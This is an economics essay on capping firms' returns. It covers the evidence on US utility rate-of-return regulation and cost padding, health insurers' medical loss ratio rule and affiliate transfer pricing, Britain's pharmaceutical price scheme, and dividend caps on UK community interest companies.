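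In *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975), Petersen tested the prediction that costs rise as the permitted return falls toward the cost of capital. Stricter regulation was associated with higher costs and a larger share of costs going to capital. But McKay found that all seven sample plants in Texas, which had no statewide commission, burned only natural gas, compared with 4 of the 46 plants in states that had one. Gas plants are cheaper to build, so the difference in fuel could explain Petersen's result. McKay also noted that utilities in Louisiana, which had both regulation and plentiful gas, overwhelmingly chose gas, which suggests that regulated companies were not avoiding it in order to build more expensive plants.

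Boyes studied plants from 1957 to 1964 and found no sign that the limit on returns affected the choice of equipment. McKay did not trust this result either, because the study had the same technical problems as Spann's. The study also covered years in which manufacturers of electrical equipment conspired to fix prices.

McKay's own test covered 39 plants and compared the cost of making each one slightly more efficient with the value of the fuel this would save. If the Averch–Johnson model is right, companies should have spent more on efficiency than the fuel savings justified. But their choices made sense only if capital cost them 16.4 to 18.6 percent a year. The other studies had put the cost at 6 to 8 percent, and at those rates the companies had bought too little efficiency. The estimate was imprecise, and the lower end of its range implied a capital cost of 7.2 to 8 percent, which suggests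 no bias in either direction.

Joskow and Noll accepted McKay's criticisms, although Noll had supervised the thesis and so was not an independent judge. They also pointed out that a negative result does not disprove the theory. McKay's test could detect excess capital only if companies had spent it on fuel efficiency. The companies could instead have built too many plants, kept too much capacity in reserve, or built a plant when buying power would have been cheaper.

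### Prices and fuel purchases

In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in American states with and without regulatory commissions in the early twentieth century and found that regulation had no significant effect. If they were right, the limit on returns probably did not constrain companies in those years, and so could not have caused them to use too much capital. But states did not adopt regulation at random, and the states that regulated may have had higher prices to begin with, which could have hidden a reduction.

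The best evidence on cost padding comes from states that, from the late 1990s, stopped basing power plants' prices on their costs. Steve Cicala's *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (2015) compared plants in these states with similar plants that were still regulated. The deregulated plants cut what they paid for coal by about 12 percent relative to the others, but there was no such drop for gas. This fits the theory that companies let costs rise when regulators can't check them, since gas has a visible market price, while utilities often buy coal under individual contracts. Deregulated plants also tended to choose less capital-intensive ways of reducing sulfur pollution, as Averch and Johnson would have predicted.

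Cicala's design is much stronger than those of the 1970s because it compares similar plants before and after a change in the law. But a deregulated plant also has to compete to sell its power, so some of the savings could come from competition rather than from removing the limit on returns. The coal result also differs from the Averch–Johnson effect. A utility earns no permitted profit on coal, so overpaying for it suggests weak incentives to save money rather than an attempt to enlarge the capital base.

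### Whether permitted returns are too high

A commission can read the interest rate on a utility's debt from its loan agreements, but it has to estimate the cost of equity, the return that shareholders require. Under the legal standard the Supreme Court set in *Bluefield* (1923) and *Hope* (1944), shareholders should receive about what they could earn on investments of similar risk, and the utility should be able to maintain its credit and raise new money. According to the lecture notes on Averch and Johnson, regulators will usually permit more than their best estimate because they must avoid setting the return below the true cost.

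Rode and Fischbeck studied 1,596 electric rate cases and compared the permitted return on equity with the interest rate on ten-year government bonds. The average gap grew from 2.77 percentage points in 1980 to 6.68 points in 2018, because interest rates fell a long way and permitted returns fell by less.

A larger gap could be justified if utility shares had become riskier. The usual way of checking is the capital asset pricing model, which estimates the return shareholders require as

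required return = riskless interest rate + beta × market risk premium.

Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the stock market, and the market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general. A company with more debt should have a higher beta, because lenders get paid before shareholders do. Rode and Fischbeck found that utilities' debt fell from $1.74 for each dollar of equity in the early 1980s to $1.05 in 2014–2018. The estimated risk of their underlying businesses also declined, as did the market risk premium. All three changes should have made the gap smaller.

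Rode and Fischbeck suggest, as one explanation, that commissions treat 10 percent as a natural minimum. As average permitted returns fell toward 10 percent between 2010 and 2015, decisions clustered at or just above 10 percent instead of spreading evenly around the average. Regulators, not managers, seem to have caused this. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that commissions often round permitted returns to whole numbers. For a utility with $500 million of equity, rounding 9.6 percent up to 10 adds $2 million a year to customers' bills, before tax.

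### The cost to customers

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis extended the comparison to gas companies, using about 3,500 decisions from 1980 to 2022, and estimated the cost of equity directly. Their central estimate is that permitted returns have mostly been 2 to 5 percentage points too high over the past three decades. The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Assumptions closer to those American commissions use give a gap of 0.5 to 2 points, but also imply that shareholders were badly underpaid in the 1980s and 1990s. That is hard to believe, since utilities kept raising and investing large sums.

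The weakest point in the case against the utilities is the assumption that shareholders' required return falls as fast as interest rates. Vermont's commission has used a rule that changes the allowed return by half as much as government bond yields change. When Dunkle Werner and Jarvis used a similar rule as the benchmark, the gap between allowed returns and the benchmark shrank to between 0 and 1 percentage point. But such a rule mostly repeats what commissions already do, so the smaller gap is not strong evidence that current returns are right.

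The central estimate implies that customers have overpaid by about $7.2 billion a year in 2019 dollars, with a range of $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion. Electricity accounted for more than four fifths of this. Private utilities' electricity sales were $204 billion in 2019, so the excess is roughly 3 percent of the average electricity bill.

Higher permitted returns also went with more investment. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis followed the same utilities from one rate case to the next and found that a 1-point increase in the gap led to 3 to 4 percent more capital. The clearest increase was in local distribution networks, and total operating costs did not clearly rise. In a later version of the paper, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026) widened the estimate to 2 to 4 percent and wrote that higher returns "correspond" to more capital, which is more cautious than saying they cause it. The caution is sensible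 because a commission that wants more construction may grant a higher return to pay for it, and some of the extra capital may be equipment that utilities bought from other companies.

In the Averch–Johnson model, a lower permitted return leads to more capital, as Petersen assumed. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found the opposite. Their result still supports the idea behind the model, that utilities have a reason to overbuild when the permitted return (s) exceeds the cost of capital (r). The result makes more sense if a utility can charge customers for whatever the commission approves, as in the example of the $100 million plant. The reward for building is then the gap between s and r, so a larger gap encourages more building.

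However, about 86 percent of the excess cost to customers is a transfer to shareholders on capital that utilities would have owned anyway. Without the extra capital from unnecessary building, the central estimate of the excess is still $6.2 billion a year.

### Using delay to keep returns high

Joskow saw the delay between rate cases as a reason for utilities to control costs, but it also lets them keep an outdated return. A utility can file a new case if its permitted return has become too low, or wait if it has become generous. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that permitted returns rise faster when interest rates go up than they fall when interest rates go down. Each additional year between rate cases was also associated with a gap about 0.14 percentage points larger.

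This fits a strategy of waiting while returns are generous but does not prove it. Interest rates fell for most of the period, so an old decision would often have become more generous without anyone planning it. The difference in speed also can't explain a permanent gap, because permitted returns in the model eventually adjust by about the same amount in both directions.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest that commissions review returns on a fixed schedule and publish their own estimate of the cost of equity first, so that the utility's request is no longer the starting point. In their data, electric and gas utilities requested returns on equity about one percentage point higher than commissions approved, while the requested and approved costs of debt almost matched. Commissions approved returns about 0.3 percentage points lower when they decided a case after a full hearing than when the parties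 settled, though the cases that settle may differ in other ways.

### The utilities' reply

Utilities argue that a low return would make it harder to raise money for the grid. In a 2013 initial decision, an administrative law judge at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, accepted a version of this argument. The judge warned that keeping returns well below 10 percent for long periods could discourage investment in New England's power lines. Rode and Fischbeck consider it possible that investors also worry about risks that past share prices do not show, such as a new environmental rule or a change in how a state regulates. They add that competition with unregulated power companies for money might have raised the return investors require.

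Evidence from other countries is mixed. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that American commissions have allowed returns up to 4 percentage points higher than Britain's regulator has, yet British utilities have still attracted enough investment. But Rode and Fischbeck cite a 2019 study of continental Europe, where courts had ruled that allowed returns were too low. American utilities' credit ratings have barely changed over 35 years, which suggests that their risk has not increased much.

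Another of the utilities' arguments is partly circular. The *Hope* standard compares a utility with other businesses of similar risk. Synapse Energy Economics' *Utility Returns on Equity* says that utilities' witnesses take these businesses to be other utilities. If each commission copies the average of the others, permitted returns can stay high for years after the cost of equity has fallen.

### Rising investment and data centers

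The dispute has become more important as utilities have asked for more money. *The Fair Authorized Investment Returns Act*, a model bill that would limit permitted returns, puts their requests for rate increases in 2025 at a record $31 billion, twice the previous year's total. Commissions usually grant less than the full amount. In Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's data, the average electric utility requested a $90 million increase and received $44 million. Requests also cover higher operating costs, so the total does not measure how much excess profit utilities want.

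The model bill's supporters also point to share prices. Utilities' parent companies typically trade at 2.0 to 2.3 times book value, the shareholders' money recorded in their accounts. Investors would pay about book value for a company they expected to earn only the return they required. London gas shares sold for twice their face value in the 1870s for a similar reason. The evidence is weaker for American utilities because their parent companies may own unregulated businesses, but a premium this large and widespread is hard to explain if permitted returns are no higher than necessary.

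A summary of the proposal, *The Fair Authorized Investment Returns Act (FAIR Act)*, estimates that utility shareholders require a return of about 6 percent, while commissions usually permit around 10 percent. The estimate multiplies a beta of 0.35 by a market risk premium of 5 percent, which adds 1.75 percentage points to the interest rate on government bonds. With a beta of 0.7 and a premium of 7 percent, the same formula would add 4.9 points, for a required return of about 9 percent. Much of the argument in a rate case is over inputs like these.

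Data centers make the permitted return matter more because they use a lot of power and may require new plants and lines. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion to serve them, half of it shareholders' money. Each extra percentage point of permitted return on equity then costs customers $10 million a year, before tax. If a data center closes early and the commission leaves the equipment in the capital base, other customers may have to pay for it. A utility that expects this has less reason than an ordinary company to question optimistic forecasts of demand. Contracts that require the data center to pay for the equipment even if it uses little power can reduce the problem.

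Higher demand also strengthens the utilities' argument about access to capital, because they may need to sell new shares to pay for construction. Setting returns too low would do more harm now than when the grid was growing slowly. This justifies paying investors the return they require, but not several percentage points more. In Roberts (2026), *Are utilities making too much money?*, Joe Daniel of the energy research group RMI discusses how regulators could close the gap between allowed and required returns without delaying necessary grid work.

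The American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025) argues that a utility's allowed return should equal its cost of capital. Utilities would then no longer profit from unnecessary building, but commissions would have to estimate the cost of equity accurately and update it often. A utility's only reward for cutting its operating costs would be keeping the savings until its next rate case, so commissions that update the return every year may still need to leave several years between reviews of those costs.

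## Profit limits on health insurers and medicine makers

The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, limits the share of revenue that insurers may keep, not their return on capital. Many insurers have reached the limit and paid money back to customers. Britain limited medicine makers' return on capital for decades, much as American states do for utilities, but it let companies exceed the target by so much that they rarely repaid anything.

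### The medical loss ratio rule

An insurer's medical loss ratio is the share of its premiums spent on medical care. The Affordable Care Act requires a ratio of at least 80 percent for insurance sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for large employers. Spending to improve the quality of care counts toward the minimum, and insurers can subtract taxes and regulatory fees from their premiums before calculating the ratio. An insurer that falls short must rebate the difference, so one that collects $100 from individuals and spends $79 on their care owes them $1.

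The calculation covers all of an insurer's business in one state and one part of the market, averaged over three years. McGough, Ortaliza and Cox (2026) explain in *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* that the rule does not apply to self-funded plans, in which an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself. About two thirds of people with insurance through work have such plans.

The other 20 percent of premiums has to cover administration and marketing as well as profit. If an insurer spends C on care, its premiums can be at most C/0.8, or 1.25C. Therefore

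profit + administration and marketing ≤ 0.25 × C.

An insurer at the limit can earn more profit only if it cuts administrative costs or if spending on care rises. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in premiums, spends exactly 80 percent of that on care and has $120 million of administrative costs. The table shows what happens if it saves $40 million by bargaining harder with hospitals, or if it lets spending on care rise by $40 million and raises premiums as far as the rule allows.

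| | At the limit | Care costs $40 million less | Care costs $40 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,050 million |
| Spending on care | $800 million | $760 million | $840 million |
| Rebate | $0 | $40 million | $0 |
| Administration | $120 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| Profit | $80 million | $80 million | $90 million |

The saving goes entirely to customers, and the insurer would lose money on it if the bargaining required extra staff. The increase in spending earns the insurer another $10 million if customers accept the higher premiums. Competition may prevent that, since customers can switch to a cheaper insurer.

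An insurer that collects $1 billion and spends $720 million on care falls below the minimum and owes a rebate of $80 million. It can pay the rebate, or spend the $80 million on more generous coverage or higher payments to doctors. Either way, it has $200 million left for administration and profit. If it instead meets the minimum by cutting premiums to $900 million, it has only $180 million left, unless the lower price attracts more customers.

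### What insurers did to comply

Before the federal rule took effect in 2011, 29 states had their own minimum ratios. But the median minimum was only 65 percent, and states rarely enforced the minimums against insurers' actual results, according to *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018). In 2010, 52 percent of people who bought their own insurance had an insurer with a ratio below 80 percent. The federal rule therefore forced a large change on some insurers and none on others, which let researchers compare the two groups.

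Cicala and colleagues used insurers' financial reports from 2005 to 2013. They averaged each insurer's ratio over 2006–2010 to estimate how far below the new minimum it would have been without the rule. Using five years reduced the risk of mistaking one unusually profitable year for a lasting difference. They then compared how claims and premiums per customer changed after 2010 at insurers below the minimum and at those already above it.

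They compared insurers in two ways. One divided them into those above and those below the minimum. The other used how far below the minimum each insurer was, to see whether an insurer at 70 percent changed more than one at 78 percent. Both methods allowed for permanent differences between insurers, changes that affected every insurer in a given year, and a separate trend among the insurers below the minimum.

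| Average effect on insurers below the minimum, 2011–2013 | Individual market | Group market |
|---|---|---|
| Medical loss ratio | Up 7.3 percentage points | Up 1.5 percentage points |
| Medical claims per customer | Up about 7% | Up about 2%, imprecise |
| Premiums per customer | No clear change | No change |

In the individual market, the affected insurers had been about 8 points below the minimum on average, and they closed almost the whole gap, mainly by paying more in claims. Claims payments rose by about 5 percent in the first year and more than 11 percent by 2013. The increase was larger for insurers that started further below the minimum. By 2013, each extra point of distance was associated with about 1 percent more in claims.

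Premiums may have fallen briefly. Using each insurer's distance from the minimum, the economists found a reduction in 2011, but over the next two years it shrank until it was indistinguishable from zero. One explanation is that insurers can cut premiums quickly but take longer to let their costs rise. The group result is weaker partly because the data combined small and large employers, which have different minimums, making it harder to tell which insurers the rule affected.

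Sicker customers are unlikely to explain the extra claims, although the act also changed who could get coverage and what it included. Even if enrollment at the affected insurers had grown by 20 percent, which is near the top of the plausible range, the new customers would have had to cost 42 percent more than existing ones to explain the result. Insurers also could not have produced it just by relabeling office expenses as quality improvement, which amounted to only about 1 percent of premiums.

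Two explanations remain, and the data are not enough to distinguish between them. Insurers may have made less effort to hold down hospital and doctors' prices, which would be a form of cost padding. Or they may have offered more generous coverage, paying bills that customers had previously paid themselves. Administrative spending at the affected insurers appears to have fallen, as it would if they employed fewer people to negotiate prices and question claims, but there was only one earlier year for comparison. Marone told the American Economic Association that "in all likelihood" some of the increase lowered customers' out-of-pocket costs. If so, those customers got some benefit for their money, and total spending on health care rose by less than insurers' claims did.

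Claims at the affected insurers had been falling slightly relative to claims elsewhere before 2011, and the size of the estimate also depends on the assumption that this would have continued. Without an adjustment for that trend, claims still jump in 2011 and keep rising. The comparison measures only differences between insurers, so it can't show whether the rule changed premiums across the whole industry.

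The rule shrank the margins of the insurers that had kept the most. But most of the money they gave up went to doctors, hospitals or patients with large bills, and little went to lowering premiums, which was the rule's purpose. An insurer that has raised its spending to 80 percent also owes its customers no rebate.

### Rebates since 2012

Insurers paid over $1 billion in rebates for 2011, the first year of the rule, then about half as much for 2012 and a third as much for 2013. In those years, many insurers moved up to the limit. Cicala and colleagues found that the share of individual customers whose insurer had a ratio below 80 percent fell from 52 percent to 30 percent by 2013, and that a new cluster of insurers had formed around the threshold. A decline in rebates is therefore poor evidence that the rule has stopped affecting behavior.

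Rebates later rose far above their first-year level. McGough and colleagues put them at $2.5 billion in 2020, the highest total so far, after insurers raised premiums steeply for 2018. Insurers paid $958 million in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2025, when 5.1 million people with individual coverage received an average of $233. Insurers' preliminary estimate for 2026 is $759 million, which would bring the total since 2012 to about $15.1 billion.

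The limit does not currently constrain most of the individual market. In 2025, insurers spent an average of 93 percent of premiums on claims, before counting spending on quality improvement. Some still expected to owe rebates because their 2023 and 2024 results were more profitable. Premiums rose by more than 20 percent for 2026, so rebates could increase again if insurers overestimated the cost of care.

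### Paying a company with the same owner

The rule limits what an insurer keeps, but not what a clinic or pharmacy earns. An insurer that owns a clinic can pay it more than the market price and count the whole payment as spending on care. In an example from Fierce Healthcare's *Experts say vertically integrated insurers, providers may be able to skirt medical loss ratio rules*, a clinic charges an outside insurer $300 for a service and its parent company's insurer $500. The extra $200 stays within the parent company and raises the insurer's loss ratio without buying any more care.

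The best evidence that insurers do this comes from Medicare Part D, where private insurers provide federally subsidized drug coverage to older Americans. The government introduced an 85 percent minimum there in 2014. *Profit Regulation and Strategic Transfer Pricing by Vertically Integrated Firms* (Kakani, Yde and colleagues, 2026) studied seven companies that owned both insurers and pharmacies, using drug claims from a fifth of Medicare customers between 2010 and 2016. It compared prices for the same insurer and drug at pharmacies the company owned and at other pharmacies.

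The two sets of prices moved together until 2012. After the government published the details of the rule in 2013, prices at the companies' own pharmacies rose 9.5 percent relative to the others. The increase was 17.8 percent for plans with ratios below 90 percent, which were most at risk from the limit, and 2.9 percent for the rest. It's hard to think of another cause that would explain both the timing and the difference between plans.

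Kakani and colleagues estimate that this added $1.2 billion to drug spending from 2014 to 2016. About a quarter of that came from outside the companies, mostly from the federal government, which pays part of the cost of expensive patients. The amount moved equaled only about 5 percent of the insurers' profits, but most plans were not close to the limit, and the companies could also have moved money to places other than pharmacies.

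The evidence on doctors is less clear and concerns mainly UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health care company by revenue. It owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare and Optum, a health services business with more than 90,000 employed or affiliated doctors. Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, compared what UnitedHealthcare and rival insurers paid medical practices under employer and individual insurance. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealthcare paid 62 percent more than its rivals to Optum practices and 38 percent more to other practices. Relative to what rivals paid, UnitedHealthcare therefore paid Optum practices about 17 percent more than other practices (1.62 / 1.38 ≈ 1.17). This difference was 61 percent where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market.

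A larger gap in those markets fits the theory, because an insurer with little competition is more likely to reach the profit limit. But the study covers a single year, so it can't show that the rule caused the gap. The study used 14 billing codes, and only 705 of its more than 385,000 observations were of UnitedHealthcare paying Optum, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study suggests UnitedHealthcare pays Optum docs more than other providers*. Brown University School of Public Health's *UnitedHealthcare pays more to its own physician practices than others, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier investigation by the news site STAT that found higher payments at 13 of 16 Optum practices. Arnold did not accuse the company of breaking the law.

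UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong," saying it cherry-picked data and its funders had known biases. The company says it pays Optum in line with other providers and could not offer competitive plans if it paid its own doctors 17 percent more. That argument is reasonable where customers have many insurers to choose from, but weaker where UnitedHealthcare has a large market share, which is where the measured gap was largest.

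Prices at the company's surgery centers are better evidence in its favor. *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures*, in Becker's ASC Review, describes a study of 2023 prices at outpatient centers, including some owned by Optum. UnitedHealthcare paid its own centers $1,690 for a colonoscopy, while rival insurers paid the same centers $3,315. The gap was smaller at other companies' centers, where UnitedHealthcare paid $2,618 and its rivals paid $3,502. On a relative measure like Arnold and Fulton's, UnitedHealthcare paid its own centers about a third less for colonoscopies and about the same for arthroscopies, a type of joint surgery. An insurer trying to raise its loss ratio would pay its own centers more.

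Some hospitals own insurers that offer plans in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. Mackleby et al. (2026), in *Most Hospitals With Vertically Integrated MA Plans Charge Similar Prices*, found that between 66 and 73 percent of these hospitals charged affiliated and unaffiliated plans similar prices, although affiliated plans paid 5.3 percent more on average.

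A high loss ratio at an insurer with its own hospitals or doctors does not by itself show that the insurer is inflating prices. *Hospital–Medicare Advantage vertical integration and medical loss ratios* (Bejarano, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) found an average ratio of 94 percent at hospital-owned insurers and 90 percent at insurers without hospital ties. But the hospital-owned insurers also paid less in claims per customer, and their ratios were high because their premiums were lower by an even larger percentage. In the individual market, *Provider-sponsored insurers, medical loss ratios, and quality ratings in ACA marketplaces* (Hua and Cho, 2026) found that insurers belonging to hospital and doctor systems had ratios 5.8 percentage points higher than other insurers. Their quality ratings were also higher, by about two thirds of a star on a five-star scale.

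Kakani and colleagues suggest applying the limit to a company's total health care profits, or tying what it pays its own pharmacies to what it pays other pharmacies. The first option would remove the reason to move money between affiliates, but a regulator would have to decide how much profit a pharmacy or surgery center should earn.

### Britain's limit on medicine makers

Britain's National Health Service buys most of the country's prescription medicines, and patents often mean that a medicine has only one seller. From 1957, the government addressed this lack of competition through a series of voluntary agreements with the industry, known from 1978 as the Pharmaceutical Price Regulation Scheme. A company could set the launch price of a new medicine if it accepted a limit on its total profit from selling branded medicines to the health service.

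Under the 2005 agreement, the target was a return of 21 percent a year on the capital a company used for this business. Companies with little capital in Britain could use a target based on sales instead. A company did not have to repay anything as soon as it passed 21 percent, because the scheme added a margin of tolerance equal to 40 percent of the target. The effective limit was therefore

21% × 1.4 = 29.4%.

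A company with £100 million of capital could keep up to £29.4 million a year in profit. If it made £35 million, it had to give up £5.6 million through repayments or lower prices. If it made £25 million, it owed nothing, even though it was above the 21 percent target. The margin gave companies a reason to keep cutting costs after they reached the target, but it also made the target a poor guide to what they could earn.

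Companies seldom had to repay anything. This does not prove that their medicines were cheap, because the profit of a multinational's British branch depends on what it pays its parent for ingredients and on its share of the group's research costs. The scheme limited how much research and marketing spending a company could count as a cost, but officials still had to judge whether prices within the group were reasonable.

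Britain's Monopolies Commission had shown in 1973 how much those prices could matter. It reported that the British subsidiary of the Swiss company Roche paid the group more than 40 times what Italian manufacturers charged for the active ingredients of the tranquilizers Librium and Valium. The Italian price understated Roche's full costs, because Italy did not then grant patents on medicines and its manufacturers had not paid for the research. But the subsidiary's accounts alone did not show how much of the difference covered research and how much was profit.

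### The 2007 review and the move to sales limits

The Office of Fair Trading, then one of Britain's competition authorities, reviewed the scheme in 2007 and recommended replacing it. Its main objection was that neither the profit limit nor the periodic price cuts tied a medicine's price to how much it helped patients. A company could charge a high price for a drug that was barely better than an old one, as long as its profit on all its medicines stayed within the limit. The Office found widely prescribed drugs that cost up to ten times as much as alternatives with very similar benefits.

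The Office of Fair Trading proposed setting drug prices according to medical benefit and estimated that this would free about £500 million a year for better treatments. The estimate measures poor value for money rather than profit above the cap, so a stricter cap might not have saved that money. A company with high costs can charge more than a drug's medical benefit justifies and still earn an ordinary return. The industry objected that the proposal could delay new medicines and make Britain less attractive for research.

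The government did not adopt the proposal in full. It negotiated more price cuts in 2009, and from 2014 it relied mainly on a limit on growth in the health service's spending on branded medicines. If total sales under the scheme grew faster than the agreed rate, companies repaid the excess through a percentage charge on their sales. The 2014 agreement allowed no growth for two years and then slightly under 2 percent a year. The 2019 agreement allowed 2 percent a year, and the 2024 agreement raises the rate in steps to 4 percent.

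Companies have repaid money every year under these agreements. The charge was 3.74 percent of sales in 2014 and 10.36 percent in 2015, and it reached 26.5 percent in 2023. A company cannot reduce the charge by padding its costs or paying a foreign parent more for ingredients, because these lower its profit but not its sales.

However, companies owe a charge on sales whether or not they can afford it. At a rate of 15 percent, a company with £100 million of sales pays £15 million whether it made a profit of £30 million or a loss. Each company also has little reason to hold back its own sales. Once total sales are above the limit, another £1 million of sales adds £1 million to the industry's repayments. If a company with 2 percent of the market made those extra sales, it would pay only about £170,000 of that at the same 15 percent rate, and its competitors would pay the rest.

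The industry has bargained hard over the rate since it became expensive. The charge on newer medicines was 22.9 percent in 2025. That December, the government agreed in a deal with the United States to hold it at 15 percent or less.

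## Dividend caps in British community interest companies and capped investor shares

The founders of a British community interest company (CIC) choose to accept a cap on investor returns, whereas Parliament and regulators imposed the caps on gas companies, insurers and medicine makers. The government created CICs in 2005 for businesses meant to serve a community that may need outside investors. It limited dividends in two ways, then dropped one of the limits in 2014 because investors and their advisers said it discouraged investment. The number of CICs has more than tripled since then, but there is little evidence that dropping the limit caused the growth.

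### The community interest test and the asset lock

To register as a CIC, a company must pass the community interest test, which it does if a reasonable person might think its activities benefit the community. Companies set up for political campaigning don't qualify. A public official, the CIC Regulator, applies the test. Each CIC reports to the Regulator every year on what it has done for its community.

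CICs also have an asset lock. A CIC can't transfer assets for less than they are worth unless the transfer benefits the community or the recipient is a charity or another body with an asset lock. Under *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005*, shareholders of a CIC that closes can get back no more than they paid in, and anything left goes to another asset-locked body.

Most CICs have no shareholders. According to the CIC Regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013), 78 percent of the 8,666 CICs in November 2013 were limited by guarantee, which means they have members but can't pay dividends. Another 10 percent had shares and could pay uncapped dividends, but only to asset-locked bodies. The dividend caps therefore applied only to the 1,107 companies, about 13 percent of the total, that could pay dividends to private investors.

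### Two limits on one dividend

The 2005 regulations limited the dividend on each share to a percentage of its paid-up value, the amount the company had received for it. The percentage was the Bank of England's base rate plus 5 points. The regulations also limited a company's total dividends to 35 percent of its distributable profits. Companies could make up for earlier low dividends, as the Victorian gas companies could, but only for those of the previous four years.

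When the rules began in July 2005, the base rate was 4.75 percent, so the limit per share was 9.75 percent, close to the old gas limit. By March 2009 the base rate had fallen to 0.5 percent and the limit to 5.5 percent. Sara Burgess, the regulator from 2007 to 2015, replaced the formula with a flat 20 percent in 2010. *The Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2014* abolished the limit per share for dividends declared from October 1, 2014. *Community interest companies*, a guide from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, confirms that the 35 percent limit on total dividends remains.

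Suppose a CIC has £100,000 of paid-up capital and £80,000 of distributable profit, with no unused allowance from earlier years.

| Rules in force | Limit per share, all shares together | Limit on total dividends | Largest dividend | Left for the company and community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | £9,750 | £28,000 | £9,750 | £70,250 |
| Late 2009 | £5,500 | £28,000 | £5,500 | £74,500 |
| 2010 to September 2014 | £20,000 | £28,000 | £20,000 | £60,000 |
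| Since October 2014 | None | £28,000 | £28,000 | £52,000 |

This company is unusually profitable for its size. If K is paid-up capital and P is distributable profit, the 20 percent limit was the tighter of the two only when

0.20 × K < 0.35 × P, or P > 0.57 × K.

A company with £100,000 of capital therefore had to make more than about £57,000 in profit a year before the limit per share restricted its dividends. If it made £30,000, the other limit already held dividends to £10,500, so the 2014 reform gave its shareholders nothing extra that year.

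The limit per share was much harsher on founders who had put in work instead of money. The regulator gave the example of a CIC whose four directors each hold a single £1 share. If it makes a profit of £2,858, 35 percent of that, or £1,000, is available for dividends. Each director could receive 20 pence under the 20 percent limit per share, but can receive £250 under the 35 percent limit alone.

The old limit also made shares hard to sell at a profit. An investor could legally sell a £1 share for £2, but the buyer could receive at most 20 pence a year in dividends, or 10 percent of the price, however much the company grew. Since 2014, a buyer has been able to share in that growth.

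### The limit on profit-linked interest

A CIC can pay ordinary commercial interest on a loan without a cap. But if the interest depends on the company's performance, the lender is much like a shareholder, and uncapped payments would easily get around the dividend rules. The 2005 regulations therefore capped this interest at 4 percentage points above the base rate, calculated on the average debt over the previous year. The regulator raised the cap to 10 percent in 2010 and 20 percent in 2014. The cap applies to all CICs, including those without shares.

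In another of the regulator's examples, a CIC owes £140,000 and has agreed to pay the lender 25 percent of its turnover. With turnover of £50,000, the payment is £12,500, which is within the old 10 percent limit of £14,000. If turnover doubled, the lender would be due £25,000. The old limit would reduce this to £14,000, while the new limit of £28,000 would allow the full payment.

In the regulator's 2013 consultation, nine respondents wanted to remove this cap, eight wanted to raise it and ten wanted to leave it alone. Burgess decided against removing it because companies sometimes accept very high rates to secure a loan, and a lender could then drain money from a CIC that became successful.

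### Complaints about the dividend caps

Stephen Lloyd, a lawyer who helped invent the CIC, called the 20 percent limit "mad" at a meeting in December 2012. He argued that the cap made CIC shares unattractive to investors, according to *20 per cent CIC cap must be scrapped, insists Stephen Lloyd*, a report in the charity-sector news outlet Civil Society.

The CIC Association, which represents the companies, asked 135 CICs about their share structure, and most considered the limit per share grossly unfair to entrepreneurs. The association proposed a milder reform that kept the 20 percent figure but applied it to the company's profit instead of the investor's original stake. With total dividends still limited to 35 percent of profit, the new limit would have restricted only an investor entitled to more than about 57 percent of the dividend.

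The companies were less sure that they wanted shareholders. Civil Society's *CIC Association recommends changes to dividend cap* (2013) reports that 49 percent of respondents to the same survey saw attracting equity investment as an opportunity, 16 percent saw it as a threat and 33 percent wanted more debate. Grants were the most popular source of money. The regulator's office had invited 7,085 companies to take part, so the 135 that responded may have been the ones that cared most about the issue.

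The regulator's consultation on the caps drew 38 responses, only six of them from CICs. Twenty-two respondents said the double cap was too cumbersome, nine disagreed and seven had no view. Funders and investment bodies were prominent among the critics, while organizations close to the cooperative movement tended to defend the caps. One fund manager wrote that its funds had never invested in a CIC and were very unlikely to do so under the existing rules. This is direct evidence that the caps deterred an investor, but that investor would benefit from looser rules.

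Defenders of the caps replied that people who invest in a social business are not mainly seeking a high return. One warned that making community interest companies more like ordinary companies would put off the investors who wanted a social venture. Burgess accepted that such investors often take lower returns in exchange for social benefits, but argued that the caps had pushed returns too low even for them.

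The risk of failure supports Burgess's argument. Suppose an investor would be satisfied with an average return of 5 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the company fails within a year and the shares become worthless. If it survives, the shares keep their value and pay a dividend of d. The investor then needs

0.9 × (1 + d) = 1.05, so d ≈ 16.7%.

The 20 percent limit allows this dividend. Under the 5.5 percent limit of 2009, the same investor would expect to lose about 5 percent, so only someone willing to subsidize the company would buy the shares.

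But the company must also earn enough to pay the dividend. Because only 35 percent of profit can go to shareholders, a dividend of 16.7 percent requires a profit of about 48 percent of paid-up capital. The limit on total dividends was therefore probably the bigger obstacle for people investing large sums, and Burgess kept it. Three respondents wanted to raise it to as much as 49 percent, which would have reduced the required profit to about 34 percent of capital. Burgess thought a higher limit would take too much from the community.

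### Whether the reform brought in investors

The 2010 change had already tested whether a looser cap would attract investors. It raised the dividend limit on newly issued shares from 5.5 to 20 percent, but Burgess found that it had not increased the use of shares. The proportion of CICs with shares stayed below 25 percent, while over 95 percent of ordinary companies had them. Burgess concluded that the remaining rules were too complicated and restrictive. Another possible explanation is that most founders of social businesses didn't want shareholders, which the survey partly supports.

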